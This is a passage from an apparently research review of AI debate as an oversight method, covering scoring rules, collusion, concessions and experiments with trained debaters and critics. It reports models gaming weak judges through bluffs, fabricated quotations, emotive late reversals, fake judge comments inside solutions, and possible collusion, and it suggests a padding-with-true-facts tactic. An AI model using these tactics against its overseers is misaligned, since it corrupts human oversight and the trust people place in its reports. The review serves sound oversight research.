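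Demski agreed that this was "really bad". The chance of a convincing dishonest reply would have to stay below 50 percent in every case, which he considered a high bar. He had already noticed that if every argument has a convincing false reply, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player can gain 1 by making the other lose 2. A debater unsure of its opponent's honesty is then better off resigning immediately. The first debater might hold back its false reply for fear of another refutation, but only if debaters are already mostly honest. Demski had no argument that they would be.

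Demski then gave up most of his case for the proposal. It was meant to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever, but in Shah's worst case, where every argument has a convincing defeater, no scoring rule singles out honesty. If convincing lies are instead hard to find during training, the dishonest debater will run out of them anyway. Demski concluded that the situation would have to be "pretty weird" for his scoring to be useful.

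This retreat seems to go a little too far. Suppose Alice can refute 90 percent of Bob's lies, he can refute 10 percent of her honest replies, and p is again 0.1. With a penalty of 1, each lie gains him 0.19 on average, because 19 percent of his lies go unanswered when the debate ends or Alice misses them. With a penalty of 2, he loses 0.62 on average by lying, so he concedes, while Alice still gains 0.82 from an honest reply. The scoring would reduce bluffing on questions like this, but developers wouldn't know which questions these were, and on others the same penalty would stop Alice from replying.

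Conceding early also limits what debaters learn in training, because two honest debaters stop almost at once and get little practice at refuting lies. Demski noted too that a common rule would undo the benefit of conceding. If the second debater has to offer its own answer before it can resign, it may have to lie when the first answer is very good.

### Kovařík's case for zero-sum rewards

Vojtěch Kovařík had argued for the opposite conclusion in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020). He saw debate as a way to help a person find flaws in an AI's proposal, and believed that debaters would reliably point out flaws only if their interests were completely opposed. He thought that penalizing both sides for an inconclusive debate and rewarding both for good answers would break debate between AI systems, although these changes would probably improve discussions between people.

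Kovařík's example, which *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes in full, is a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out raises the critic's chance of winning by 5 percent but has a 10 percent chance of confusing the judge. If confusion leads to a draw, the critic will mention the flaw. If confusion makes both debaters lose, mentioning it becomes counterproductive.

Whether it does depends on how well the critic is already doing. Let a win be worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and suppose the flaw adds 5 percentage points to the critic's chance of winning whenever the judge isn't confused. A critic with a 60 percent chance gets 0.60 by staying quiet. Mentioning the flaw gets 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.635 if confusion is a draw, but only 0.585 if both lose. The break-even point is 45 percent. Above it, an honest critic hides a real flaw, and below it the critic speaks up. If confusion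 costs both debaters 0.45 more than an ordinary loss, no critic gains by mentioning the flaw. (If the 5 points already allow for the confusion, treating it as an ordinary loss silences nobody, and the extra cost has to exceed 0.5.)

Punishing both debaters when the judge is confused deters deliberate muddying. Suppose Bob has a 10 percent chance of winning and can confuse the judge 30 percent of the time without otherwise changing his chances. If confusion counts as a draw, worth half a win, muddying raises his reward from 0.10 to 0.22. If both debaters lose, it lowers his reward to 0.07. But the rule doesn't deter a bold lie that might win outright, because a debater who is far behind has little to lose if the lie confuses the judge. It mainly makes honest critics with a good chance of winning more cautious, since they have much more to lose.

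Kovařík worried more broadly that once the total reward can vary, debaters have to weigh exposing each other's flaws against keeping the total high. Under Demski's scoring, every successful defeater lowers the combined score by 1, so debaters who never criticize each other do better together than those who do. In a zero-sum game, the total is fixed, so debaters have nothing to gain jointly.

Demski thought that this worry about collusion treated trained models too much like people. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players do best together by cooperating, but each does better individually by defecting. Training each one only on its own immediate reward will therefore teach both to defect. He allowed that a model might develop goals of its own and collude to pursue them, but regarded this as a problem for AI safety in general. Zero-sum rewards don't rule out such collusion, and Kenton and colleagues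 warn that two already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge. Their approach relies on starting with models that don't collude and training them so that neither gains by holding back.

Shah's objection is harder to answer because it doesn't require collusion. In his scenario, the second debater stays silent to protect its own score, and training each debater on its immediate reward would only reinforce that silence.

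### Draws

Letting the judge declare a draw and split the reward equally keeps the game zero-sum, and Bob can no longer win outright by confusing the judge.

But the losing debater still gets half the reward if he confuses the judge, as he does under Bowman's norm for undecided debates. That is at least as much as he would average if a confused judge picked the winner at random, and more than he would get from a threshold verdict if the judge still leaned towards Alice. An honest debater with a complicated case loses that difference. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debates that allowed draws did no better than training with a judge and no critic.

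### A critic that may agree

OpenAI's recursive rules let a debater make a limited concession while keeping the debate zero-sum. Under the rules in *Writeup*, a debater who accepts an objection adds it to their argument and continues with the amended version. This gives Bob a reason to drop a bad point when doing so improves his overall chances, but not to concede the debate.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic decide whether to agree with the proposer's answer. The game isn't zero-sum, because both debaters can win or both can lose, so a critic facing a correct answer no longer has to invent a flaw. But they studied existing models without training them on this game, so they didn't test whether the critic would learn to choose honestly. Permission to agree isn't enough by itself. Kenton and colleagues instructed a critic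 to confirm correct solutions but still rewarded it when the judge rejected those solutions, and by late in training it rarely conceded.

Suppose instead that the critic earns 1 whenever the verdict matches its stance. If the answer is correct and the best attack would fool the judge 10 percent of the time, attacking earns 0.1 and agreeing earns at least 0.9, so the critic concedes. Now suppose the answer is wrong, and the critic knows of a real flaw that would convince the judge 30 percent of the time. Attacking earns 0.3 and agreeing earns at least 0.7, so the critic endorses an answer it knows is wrong. An honest critic therefore earns less than a dishonest one whenever the flaw is hard to explain. Under the usual zero-sum reward, the critic would have attacked, because it would earn nothing if the judge accepted the answer.

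Counting agreement as a draw makes the game zero-sum again. If the debaters agree, each gets half the reward, and if they disagree, the winner gets all of it. The critic then attacks only when it has a better than even chance of winning, which removes most bluffs. But the proposer gets the same half for a correct answer that nobody disputes as for a wrong answer whose flaw the critic can't explain. It gets the most from a correct answer that tempts the critic into a losing attack.

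Kenton and colleagues defend a critic that always attacks. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer, so they want that answer to survive the strongest possible criticism. They compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the client's case regardless of guilt, and they accept that the critic may lie. On this view, developers gain little when the critic concedes to a correct answer, and if it concedes to a wrong one, they miss the objection they needed.

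*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further than a free critic by letting either debater adopt the other's answer. In each turn, both debaters look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, and then keep their answer or switch. They stop when they agree or run out of turns. On expert-level questions, judges reached the right answer 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent in standard debates.

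The models in Jiang and colleagues' set-up start with two different answers, one of them right, so 49.2 percent is about what a judge would get by guessing. If the judge guesses when the debaters disagree and accepts whatever they agree on, letting the debaters switch answers helps as long as they settle on the right answer more often than the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on the wrong answer an agreement trap. They assume that the models mostly follow the instruction to seek the truth, and say that a fundamentally dishonest model would threaten their protocol as much as it would threaten debate. Their result shows that concessions can be informative when debaters make them in good faith. If developers rewarded agreement, a stubborn debater with a wrong answer could benefit by waiting for its honest opponent to give in.

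### Fines for spurious critiques

Developers could instead penalize a critic whenever the proposer shows that its critique was spurious. Suppose the critic earns 0 for conceding and 1 for a critique that succeeds, and loses F for one that the judge finds spurious. If a critique succeeds with probability b and is otherwise always penalized, its expected reward is b − F(1 − b), which is positive only when b is above F / (1 + F). A penalty of 0.25 deters spurious critiques that succeed less than 20 percent of the time, and a penalty of 1 deters those that succeed less than half the time.

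If the proposer receives the fine, the two rewards still add up to 1. Demski said he didn't see how zero-sum scoring could make a losing debater concede, though he allowed that such rules might exist. Giving the fine to the proposer is one such rule, so developers can make conceding worthwhile without creating a joint reward for the debaters to protect. However, it also gives the proposer a reason to write correct solutions that look wrong, in the hope of collecting the fine.

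The larger difficulty is that the judge decides which critiques are spurious, so a bluff that fools the judge escapes the fine. A critic may find a real but subtle flaw that the judge would recognize only 30 percent of the time and otherwise call spurious. That critic stays silent once the fine exceeds about 0.43, and so does a bluffer with the same chance of success. Developers could reserve the fine for critiques that the proposer refutes in a way the judge can check, such as an objection that misquotes the solution. That would spare more of the honest critics, but vague complaints about rigour or clarity would go unpunished.

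### Simultaneous final statements

The last repair is meant to remove the advantage of speaking last, though it leaves the rewards zero-sum. Both debaters write their final statements without seeing each other's, so neither can save a reply until the opponent can no longer answer. The rules in *Writeup* have both sides move at the same time partly for this reason, and Elasky and colleagues use simultaneous rebuttals.

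If Alice and Bob give their final statements at the same time, Alice also loses the chance to answer anything new in Bob's. With a random speaking order, she gets to answer his last lie about half the time. The judge could ignore new claims in final statements, but Bob can present a new claim as a reply to an old one.

Even if neither debater lies, having both make their final statements at the same time may not help the true answer win. In the swinging debate from Kovařík and Carey, the last speaker could choose which answer the judge believed. If both debaters make their last move together, each has to guess whether the other will reveal a feature, and neither can do better than choosing at random. The debater with the true answer then wins half the time, the same as if a coin toss decided who spoke last. A simultaneous ending also doesn't prevent stalling, which takes effect before the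 final statements begin.

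## Experiments in which one debater must defend a wrong answer

The scoring rule affects what a losing debater could gain, but experiments are needed to measure how often its tactics work. When experimenters assign one debater the wrong answer, they can count how often the judge believes it. That debater isn't always losing, but it has to win without a sound argument, so its win rate indicates how well bluffing, confusion and selective evidence work against an honest opponent.

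### From the image game to language models

In the 2018 image experiment, the judge was a classifier that recognized handwritten digits from a few pixels. The debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one to support the right digit and the other to support a wrong one. The liar could reveal only real pixels, so it had to pick ones that suggested a different digit. It won 11.1 percent of games when the judge saw six pixels and 14.8 percent when the judge saw four. Irving and colleagues' debaters searched for good moves but weren't trained, so the experiment didn't show whether training would help the liar.

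In the short-story debates between people run by Michael and colleagues, judges chose the right answer about 84 percent of the time, so the debater defending the wrong answer won roughly one debate in six. Judges were right only 74 percent of the time in consultancies, where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Nearly half of the errors in debates came from mistakes by the honest debater, while about half of the errors in consultancies came from the adviser hiding the relevant evidence. Greater skill should make the first kind of error rarer and the second more common.

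*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes experiments in which Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Claude to win debates with one speech per side. Nobody could answer a bluff in this format, and the training didn't make the judge significantly more accurate.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made debaters more persuasive without training them, for example by having a model write several speeches and keeping the most convincing one. The wrong side won 24 percent of debates before AI judges, compared with a 52 percent error rate for AI judges who had only the question. For human judges, the figures were 12 and 40 percent. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, so persuasiveness helped the right side more, although this trend was unclear among the strongest models. All these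 language experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, and on those, debate wasn't consistently more accurate than having the judge answer alone.

### How training changed the odds

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training debaters can make the judge more accurate. Their debaters were copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo. The only parts of the story the judge saw were the passages the debaters quoted. Each speech earned a credence reward, which was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. Arnesen and colleagues compared speeches in pairs, and scored each speech by playing out every branch of the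 debate and averaging the judge's confidence over the endings that followed it.

Under this reward, a debater that was far behind had as much to learn as one that was far ahead. If one speech left the judge's confidence in the debater's answer at 0.2 and its alternative left it at 0.1, the model was trained to prefer the better speech about two thirds of the time. The target was the same for 0.8 and 0.7.

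Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 percent. To measure the judge's accuracy, Arnesen and colleagues had each version debate a copy of itself, so that both sides were equally skilled. The judge was right about 4 percentage points more often with the fully trained debaters than with the untrained ones, so training helped the debater defending the right answer more than its opponent. Even so, the debater defending the wrong answer won about 23 percent of debates across all versions.

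When Arnesen and colleagues let the model choose which answer to defend, it picked the right one 66 percent of the time. The debater defending the wrong answer won 17.5 percent of debates on those questions, compared with 34.3 percent on questions where the model would have picked the wrong answer. On both kinds of question, the judge's accuracy rose with training.

Judges were right 77 percent of the time in debates and 75 percent when they read speeches by two advisers who had never seen each other's arguments. They were also as accurate after a single round of speeches, which left no room for replies, as after two. The honest debater therefore probably won because the story contained more evidence for its side, not because it refuted its opponent. This is good news about the judge, but it does little to support Shah's argument that an honest debater wins by answering each bluff. Either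 these debaters didn't answer bluffs effectively or the judge ignored their answers.

Training against an opponent affected what the models learned. The fully trained debater quoted 96 percent more words from the story than the untrained one. A consultant trained with no opponent quoted 70 percent fewer, and 98 percent of the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first. The judge accepted the consultant's answer 36 percent of the time before training and 50 percent afterwards, but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Part of this gain looks like judge hacking. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced the judge with an untrained GPT-4o, the debaters' win rates correlated closely with those under the original judge (0.98), while the consultants' correlated much less (0.51).

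### Frozen and trained judges in the image game

A 2026 version of the image game varied the players' skill and the judge's training. It also let the first agent name any answer, so the game could show whether an agent would choose a wrong answer because it expected the judge to accept it.

The experimenters divided each picture into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them. The first agent said what the picture was of, then revealed cells to raise the judge's confidence in that answer. In a debate, a second agent revealed half of the cells and tried to lower the judge's confidence. The experimenters controlled the agents' skill through quantilization, in which an agent ranks its possible moves and picks at random from the best few. An agent that always takes the top move plays perfectly, and one that picks from the whole list plays at random.

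The table shows how often the first agent answered correctly when the judge was frozen after training only on randomly chosen cells. In the "whitened" sets, the experimenters removed the simple statistical differences between kinds of picture, leaving only subtler patterns to recognize.

| Pictures | Random play | Perfect play, no opponent | Perfect play, with an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
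| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Without an opponent, skill made the first agent less honest. It could find the rare cells that made the judge confident in a wrong answer, and it named that answer because doing so earned a higher reward. An equally skilled opponent removed most of this incentive but didn't help the first agent find many right answers that random play would have missed. Debate at its best level of skill never beat random play by more than 2.9 percentage points.

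A stronger opponent generally made the first agent's answers more accurate and the judge's less accurate. With perfect play on the whitened digits, the first agent named the right digit 93 percent of the time, but the judge, who saw only the revealed cells, recognized it only 73 percent of the time. An opponent that obscures the evidence can therefore lead the judge to a wrong verdict while improving the answers that developers would keep after training.

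The experimenters then trained the judge during the game, adjusting it towards the true labels after each batch of pictures, and the agents chose their next moves against the adjusted judge. When this judge could also see the first agent's answer, the lone agent was right about 94.4 percent of the time on the ordinary digits. The best debate reached 94.1 percent, and no form of debate clearly did better on the other pictures. The trained judge usually accepted the first agent's answer but became less confident when the cells exposed it as false. Much of what an agent gained by misleading the frozen judge therefore came from that judge's lack of training on evidence chosen by agents, and the opponent helped mainly by compensating for this.

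Knowing who had revealed each cell also helped a judge that couldn't see the first agent's answer. In two-turn debates, it recognized 92.3 percent of the digits, while a judge that saw the same kind of evidence in shuffled order recognized 87.0 percent.

One scoring rule let the second agent escape a losing position by copying the first agent's answer. Both agents named a digit, and the second agent's payoff depended on the difference between the judge's confidence in the two answers. If the first agent had named the right digit, the second did best by naming it too. Both payoffs were then zero whatever the cells showed, so neither agent gained by revealing useful ones. The judge that couldn't see their answers recognized only about 58 percent of digits, slightly fewer than the frozen judge did with four random cells. Making the second agent wait until all the cells were visible before naming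 its answer raised this to 88 percent in two-turn debates. The second agent could still copy the right answer, but the cells were now chosen before it was settled whether they would affect the payoffs.

These pictures contain no arguments, so they can't test obfuscation or false claims, and training the judge required the true labels.

### A judge who can check a few facts

Marcellino (2026), in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, tested debates in which the judge could check little or nothing for itself. Marcellino used a language model to invent three continents, each with a one-page description of its history and politics, and to write 106 questions about them, each with a right and a wrong answer. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, both given the description, debated each question three times. The judge could not see the description, but it could ask another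 model that had it whether the text supported a particular claim. The table gives the dishonest debater's win rate with a judge as large as the debaters and with an 8-billion-parameter judge.

| Fact checks allowed | 70-billion judge | 8-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

(The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. The others come from 318 each.)

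With no fact checks, the larger judge had to take every factual claim on trust, yet the dishonest debater almost never won. Its opponent was informed and could dispute its false claims, so they weren't completely unverifiable. The dishonest debater may also have made too few false claims for the lack of fact checks to matter. In the sample exchange that Marcellino published, it accepts the honest debater's main figures and argues about what they mean.

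Allowing a few checks made the judge worse. In most of the larger judge's new errors, it checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the other model wrongly reported it as false. In one case, the judge asked whether a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and contained no mention of a dispute, but the other model answered no. The smaller judge usually erred by confirming a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then concluding that this debater had the better case.

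The smaller judge's mistake suggests a tactic missing from earlier discussions of unverifiable claims. A losing debater could fill its speeches with true, easily checked statements so that the judge's trust in them spreads to the debater's conclusion. Marcellino's debaters had no training that would have led them to use this tactic. A debater trained against such a judge might learn it, unless its opponent learned to point out that the facts were irrelevant.

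The gap between the two judges also suggests that the judge's ability matters a lot. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports a similar pattern for debates on a standard test of truthfulness. The debaters' success stayed flat as they became more capable, while the judge's success rose with its general ability.

### Judges who start with the wrong answer

The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates began with no strong opinion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who did have one, and arranged for about half of them to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated specific statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each made three contributions of up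 to 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one debate.

In the main experiment, 58.7 percent of people chose the false statement before the debate and 42.4 percent chose it afterwards. The honest debater started behind, so it usually had more to gain from changing the judge's mind. With a single consultant, the share who chose the false statement rose only slightly, from 48.8 to 51.3 percent.

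The improvement from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but 42.4 percent is still a high win rate for the wrong side. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and with so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 53 percent. So the experiment doesn't establish that the honest side wins most debates in front of people like these judges. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but their own significance test doesn't support this (p = 1.0).

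AI judges had less to correct, and debate sometimes made them less accurate. When GPT-5.2 judged without an induced prior belief, debate reduced its error rate from 15.2 to 9.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's error rate rose from 14.7 to 21.1 percent, although this could be chance (p = 0.068). A debater with a wrong answer may therefore do better or worse depending on which model is judging, even when the models are about equally accurate before the debate.

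Using several judges helped more when the judges were people than when they were AI models. When groups of people used weighted voting, the wrong side's share fell from 54.2 to 34.7 percent. No way of combining AI judges produced a significant gain. In discussions among similar judges, a minority that began with the right answer gave it up more often than a wrong minority adopted the right one, even when the right minority was more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive, all else being equal. But this result concerns how judges persuade each other, and the pattern reversed in panels of different kinds of judges.

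### What assigned sides leave out

Today's models may be unusually bad at defending wrong answers, which would make the win rates too low. Researchers at New York University ran two pilots in which people who couldn't code judged debates about computer programs. According to *NYU code debates update postmortem*, they dropped the project chiefly because GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wouldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. On harder questions, both sides made too many mistakes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used subjective questions, found that models were more persuasive when they agreed with the side they were defending. But in direct comparisons, their arguments for the side they disagreed with were rated as better written or reasoned. A model trained for long enough to defend assigned wrong answers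 might lose this handicap, but Arnesen and colleagues' training was short by that standard.

Most of these debates were also free-form, meaning no rule forced the debaters to narrow their disagreement to one step. A dishonest debater can change the subject in such a debate, whereas OpenAI's recursive rules would hold it to the disputed point. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) is about this format.

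A more basic limitation is that we can't tell from a win rate whether a debater would choose the wrong answer if it could. Suppose the wrong side wins 16 percent of debates. It might have a 16 percent chance of winning on every question, in which case a debater that cares only about winning should always choose the right answer. Or it might be certain to win on 16 percent of questions and certain to lose on the rest, in which case the same debater should choose the wrong answer on the questions where it would win. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but training would produce an honest model only in the first. The difference between Arnesen and colleagues' two kinds of question suggests that actual debates fall somewhere between these two cases.

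*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes comparing an agent's score when it argues for the true answer with its score when it argues for the false one. This comparison is closer to what training responds to than the judge's accuracy is. But to predict which answers a model would choose, researchers would need the comparison for each question, because the true answer can score much higher on average even when the false answer scores higher on a minority of questions.

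Letting debaters choose which answer to defend gives more direct evidence than assigning them sides. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did so in 2024, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debates than in consultancies. But debaters who choose freely can both be wrong. When that happened in experiments by Elasky and Nakasako, judges tended to endorse a plausible argument, and reading a debate made them more likely to do so. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of their 16 conditions, and showing the judge only the debaters' answers worked at least as well as either. Experiments with assigned sides can't detect this failure, because one of the two answers is always right.

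None of these experiments directly compares a threshold reward with a credence reward. The 2018 game used a threshold and the 2026 image game used the judge's confidence, but the games differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the reward's effect. Khan, Marcellino and Carro and their colleagues didn't train debaters. Arnesen and colleagues came closest, with the version trained without regard to how much better one speech was than the other, but that wasn't a threshold reward. A proper test would involve training one set of debaters on each reward, with the same questions and judge, and counting how often each set makes risky claims when it is behind.

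## Experiments in which a critic must attack a correct answer

Unlike a debater with an assigned answer, a critic has to work out for itself whether the proposer's solution is right. If the solution is right, the critic is rewarded only if the judge makes a mistake. In 2026, two teams trained language models to play this role. Wells and colleagues' critic ended up condemning both right and wrong solutions. Kenton and colleagues had to limit how much their critic could write to stop it from winning almost every debate.

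### Harsh critiques and late reversals

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, as both proposer and critic on the harder problems from a standard collection of competition mathematics. The frozen judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of the Qwen model. Debates had either two turns, a solution and a critique, or four, with a rebuttal by the proposer and a final reply by the critic added. The critic had the last word in both versions.

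For comparison, the team trained one proposer without a critic and another on the true answers. All the proposers became more accurate on problems held back from training. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the true answers. With the Qwen judge, the results were too close to rank. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

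Meanwhile, in four-turn debates before the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate as a proof, repeatedly and in emotive language. It had also learned to say in its first critique that the solution appeared correct and then declare it incorrect in its final turn.

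This reversal exploits the order of the turns. The proposer's only rebuttal came between the critic's two contributions, so the critic could agree at first, leaving the proposer nothing to rebut, and then attack when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge could see the contradiction in the transcript, but the critic's emphatic language still persuaded the Llama judge.

The proposer could keep improving because its training compared eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the critic is so effective that the judge accepts only 10 percent of correct solutions and 2 percent of wrong ones. If four of the eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.06. A correct attempt earns 0.04 more than that on average and a wrong one 0.04 less, so training still favours correct solutions. The proposer learns from the gap between the two acceptance rates, even if both are low. But when the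 judge rejects all eight attempts, their rewards are equal and the proposer learns nothing. That happens about 60 percent of the time in this example, so learning is slow, and it would stop if the judge rejected everything.

The experiment was preliminary. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the team had spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for training without a critic. It had also capped each turn, including the private reasoning, at 768 tokens (roughly 500 to 600 words). Kenton and colleagues think the cap was meant to weaken a model that had already nearly mastered these problems. If so, part of the proposer's improvement may have come from learning to reason briefly.

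### What happened without a word limit

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both roles before a frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67 percent of the held-out problems by itself. The debaters could reason privately at any length, and the judge saw only what they wrote afterwards. The researchers warned the judge that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions, and instructed it to ignore persuasive language.

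The warning wasn't enough in preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques. The critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, whereas in the Qwen experiment it had kept rising even though the judge rejected many correct solutions. It probably collapsed because every solution gets the same reward, near zero, when the critic always wins. The cap of 768 tokens in the Qwen experiment may have prevented this by accident.

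Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. Proposers trained with these shorter critiques peaked slightly higher than proposers trained without a critic.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

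The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers, a gain of only 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The critic made a more important difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the judge's rewards kept rising while the proposer's accuracy fell, because the proposer had learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. One solution to a counting problem included an imaginary critic who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who found the logic clean, and the real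 judge accepted its wrong answer. With a real critic, the proposer didn't develop this habit, and its accuracy stayed close to the peak. Developers who lack the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they would value this stability more than 2 extra points.

### Concessions and quibbles

Under each of two prompts, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later. The usual prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. The alternative told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution or, if it couldn't find an error, to point the judge to the part most worth checking without suggesting that the solution was right. By late in training, the critic behaved the same way under both prompts.

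The trained critic relied on two kinds of criticism. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. It also quibbled about the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers could be complex. These quibbles occasionally won some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

Rewarding the critic with its share of the eight votes made the quibbles worth learning. If a quibble about a correct solution has a one in eight chance of winning each vote, it earns 0.125 on average, while a concession earns 0, so training favours the quibble. If the developers instead gave the whole reward to the side with the most votes, the critic would need at least five. A quibble would win that many only about once in 800 debates, so training would almost never reward it. This fits the theoretical prediction that fractional rewards discourage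 all-or-nothing gambles but encourage a losing debater to create a little doubt.

Kenton and colleagues didn't train a critic on majority verdicts for comparison, so this isn't a controlled test. With a single verdict per debate, the critic's average reward for the quibble would have been the same 0.125. A majority rule would also have given the critic less reason to mention real gaps that persuade the judge only some of the time.

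Some bluffs failed completely. In one problem, the task was to find the values for which three expressions containing logarithms form a geometric sequence. The proposer correctly answered 64 and 1/4, after separately ruling out the case in which the first term is zero. The critic claimed that treating this case separately contradicted the rest of the solution. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection in the only vote that Kenton and colleagues published. The critic could have raised a better quibble, since the answer 1/4 gives the terms −2, 0 and 0, which some textbooks don't count as a geometric sequence.

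It's unclear whether the critic recognized correct solutions when it attacked them. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly according to the true answers, and it learned to do so reasonably well. The model could therefore learn to recognize correct solutions, but the critics in the debates may not have used this ability. When they instead rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whether by confirming the solution or refuting it, the critic improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent or too hard to change. Learning to exploit this judge's weaknesses was apparently easier than learning to persuade it of the truth.

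Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in training to see when each role stopped improving. The critic clearly improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for the first 40 percent. After that, neither consistently beat its opponent's earlier or later versions, and the runs showed no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues feared.

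The team tried allowing draws, without success. The paper doesn't explain how a draw affected the rewards, so this trial can't show whether critics were making debates confusing in order to earn one.

### Fabricated quotations and the value of a reply

Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, to see what happens when the judge can't check much for itself. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic made up quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it added bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were nearly always about copying mistakes.

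The judge could have checked these claims by looking for the quotation in the solution, which it had in front of it. But the weakened judge had no room to reason before giving its verdict, so false claims that could be checked worked about as well as uncheckable ones. The ordinary judge, which worked through solutions step by step, mostly faced quibbles and complaints about missing steps. The model and the form of the reward were the same in both cases, so the judge's ability seems to have determined how boldly the critic lied.

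In another version, the proposer could answer the critique before the weakened judge decided. The judge's verdicts stayed more reliable during training than they did without the reply, and the proposer's accuracy was nearly as high as with the ordinary judge and no reply. In one debate, the critic asked the judge to examine a derivative but didn't name any error in it. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge rightly accepted the solution.

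This is better evidence than the earlier story debates for Rohin Shah's view that an honest opponent can defeat bluffs by answering them. However, the proposer's replies also became aggressive, with capital letters and accusations against the critic, so some of their effect may have come from their aggression. The replies made no difference with the ordinary judge, whose performance had already held up without them.

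Kenton and colleagues went further by instructing both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. They told the proposer to hide a mistake that led to a wrong answer, and the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones. During training, the proposer stopped following its instruction and solved the problems correctly, because correct solutions earned the reward more easily. The critic kept claiming arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge kept accepting those claims. The judge's verdicts were worse than in debates with an ordinary critic, yet the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy.

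### Being behind, speaking last and writing at length

If the critic bluffs only because it is behind, it should bluff mostly against correct solutions and stop when it is winning.

The critics' most successful tactics don't follow that pattern. In the Qwen experiment, the critic condemned wrong solutions as harshly as correct ones. In the early Gemini runs, the critic kept writing long critiques while it was winning almost every time, so they were unlikely to be a response to losing. Long critiques, emotive language and attacks made too late for the proposer to answer all made the judge more likely to reject a solution, whether or not it was right. Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's advantage to the order of play. The critic reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack.

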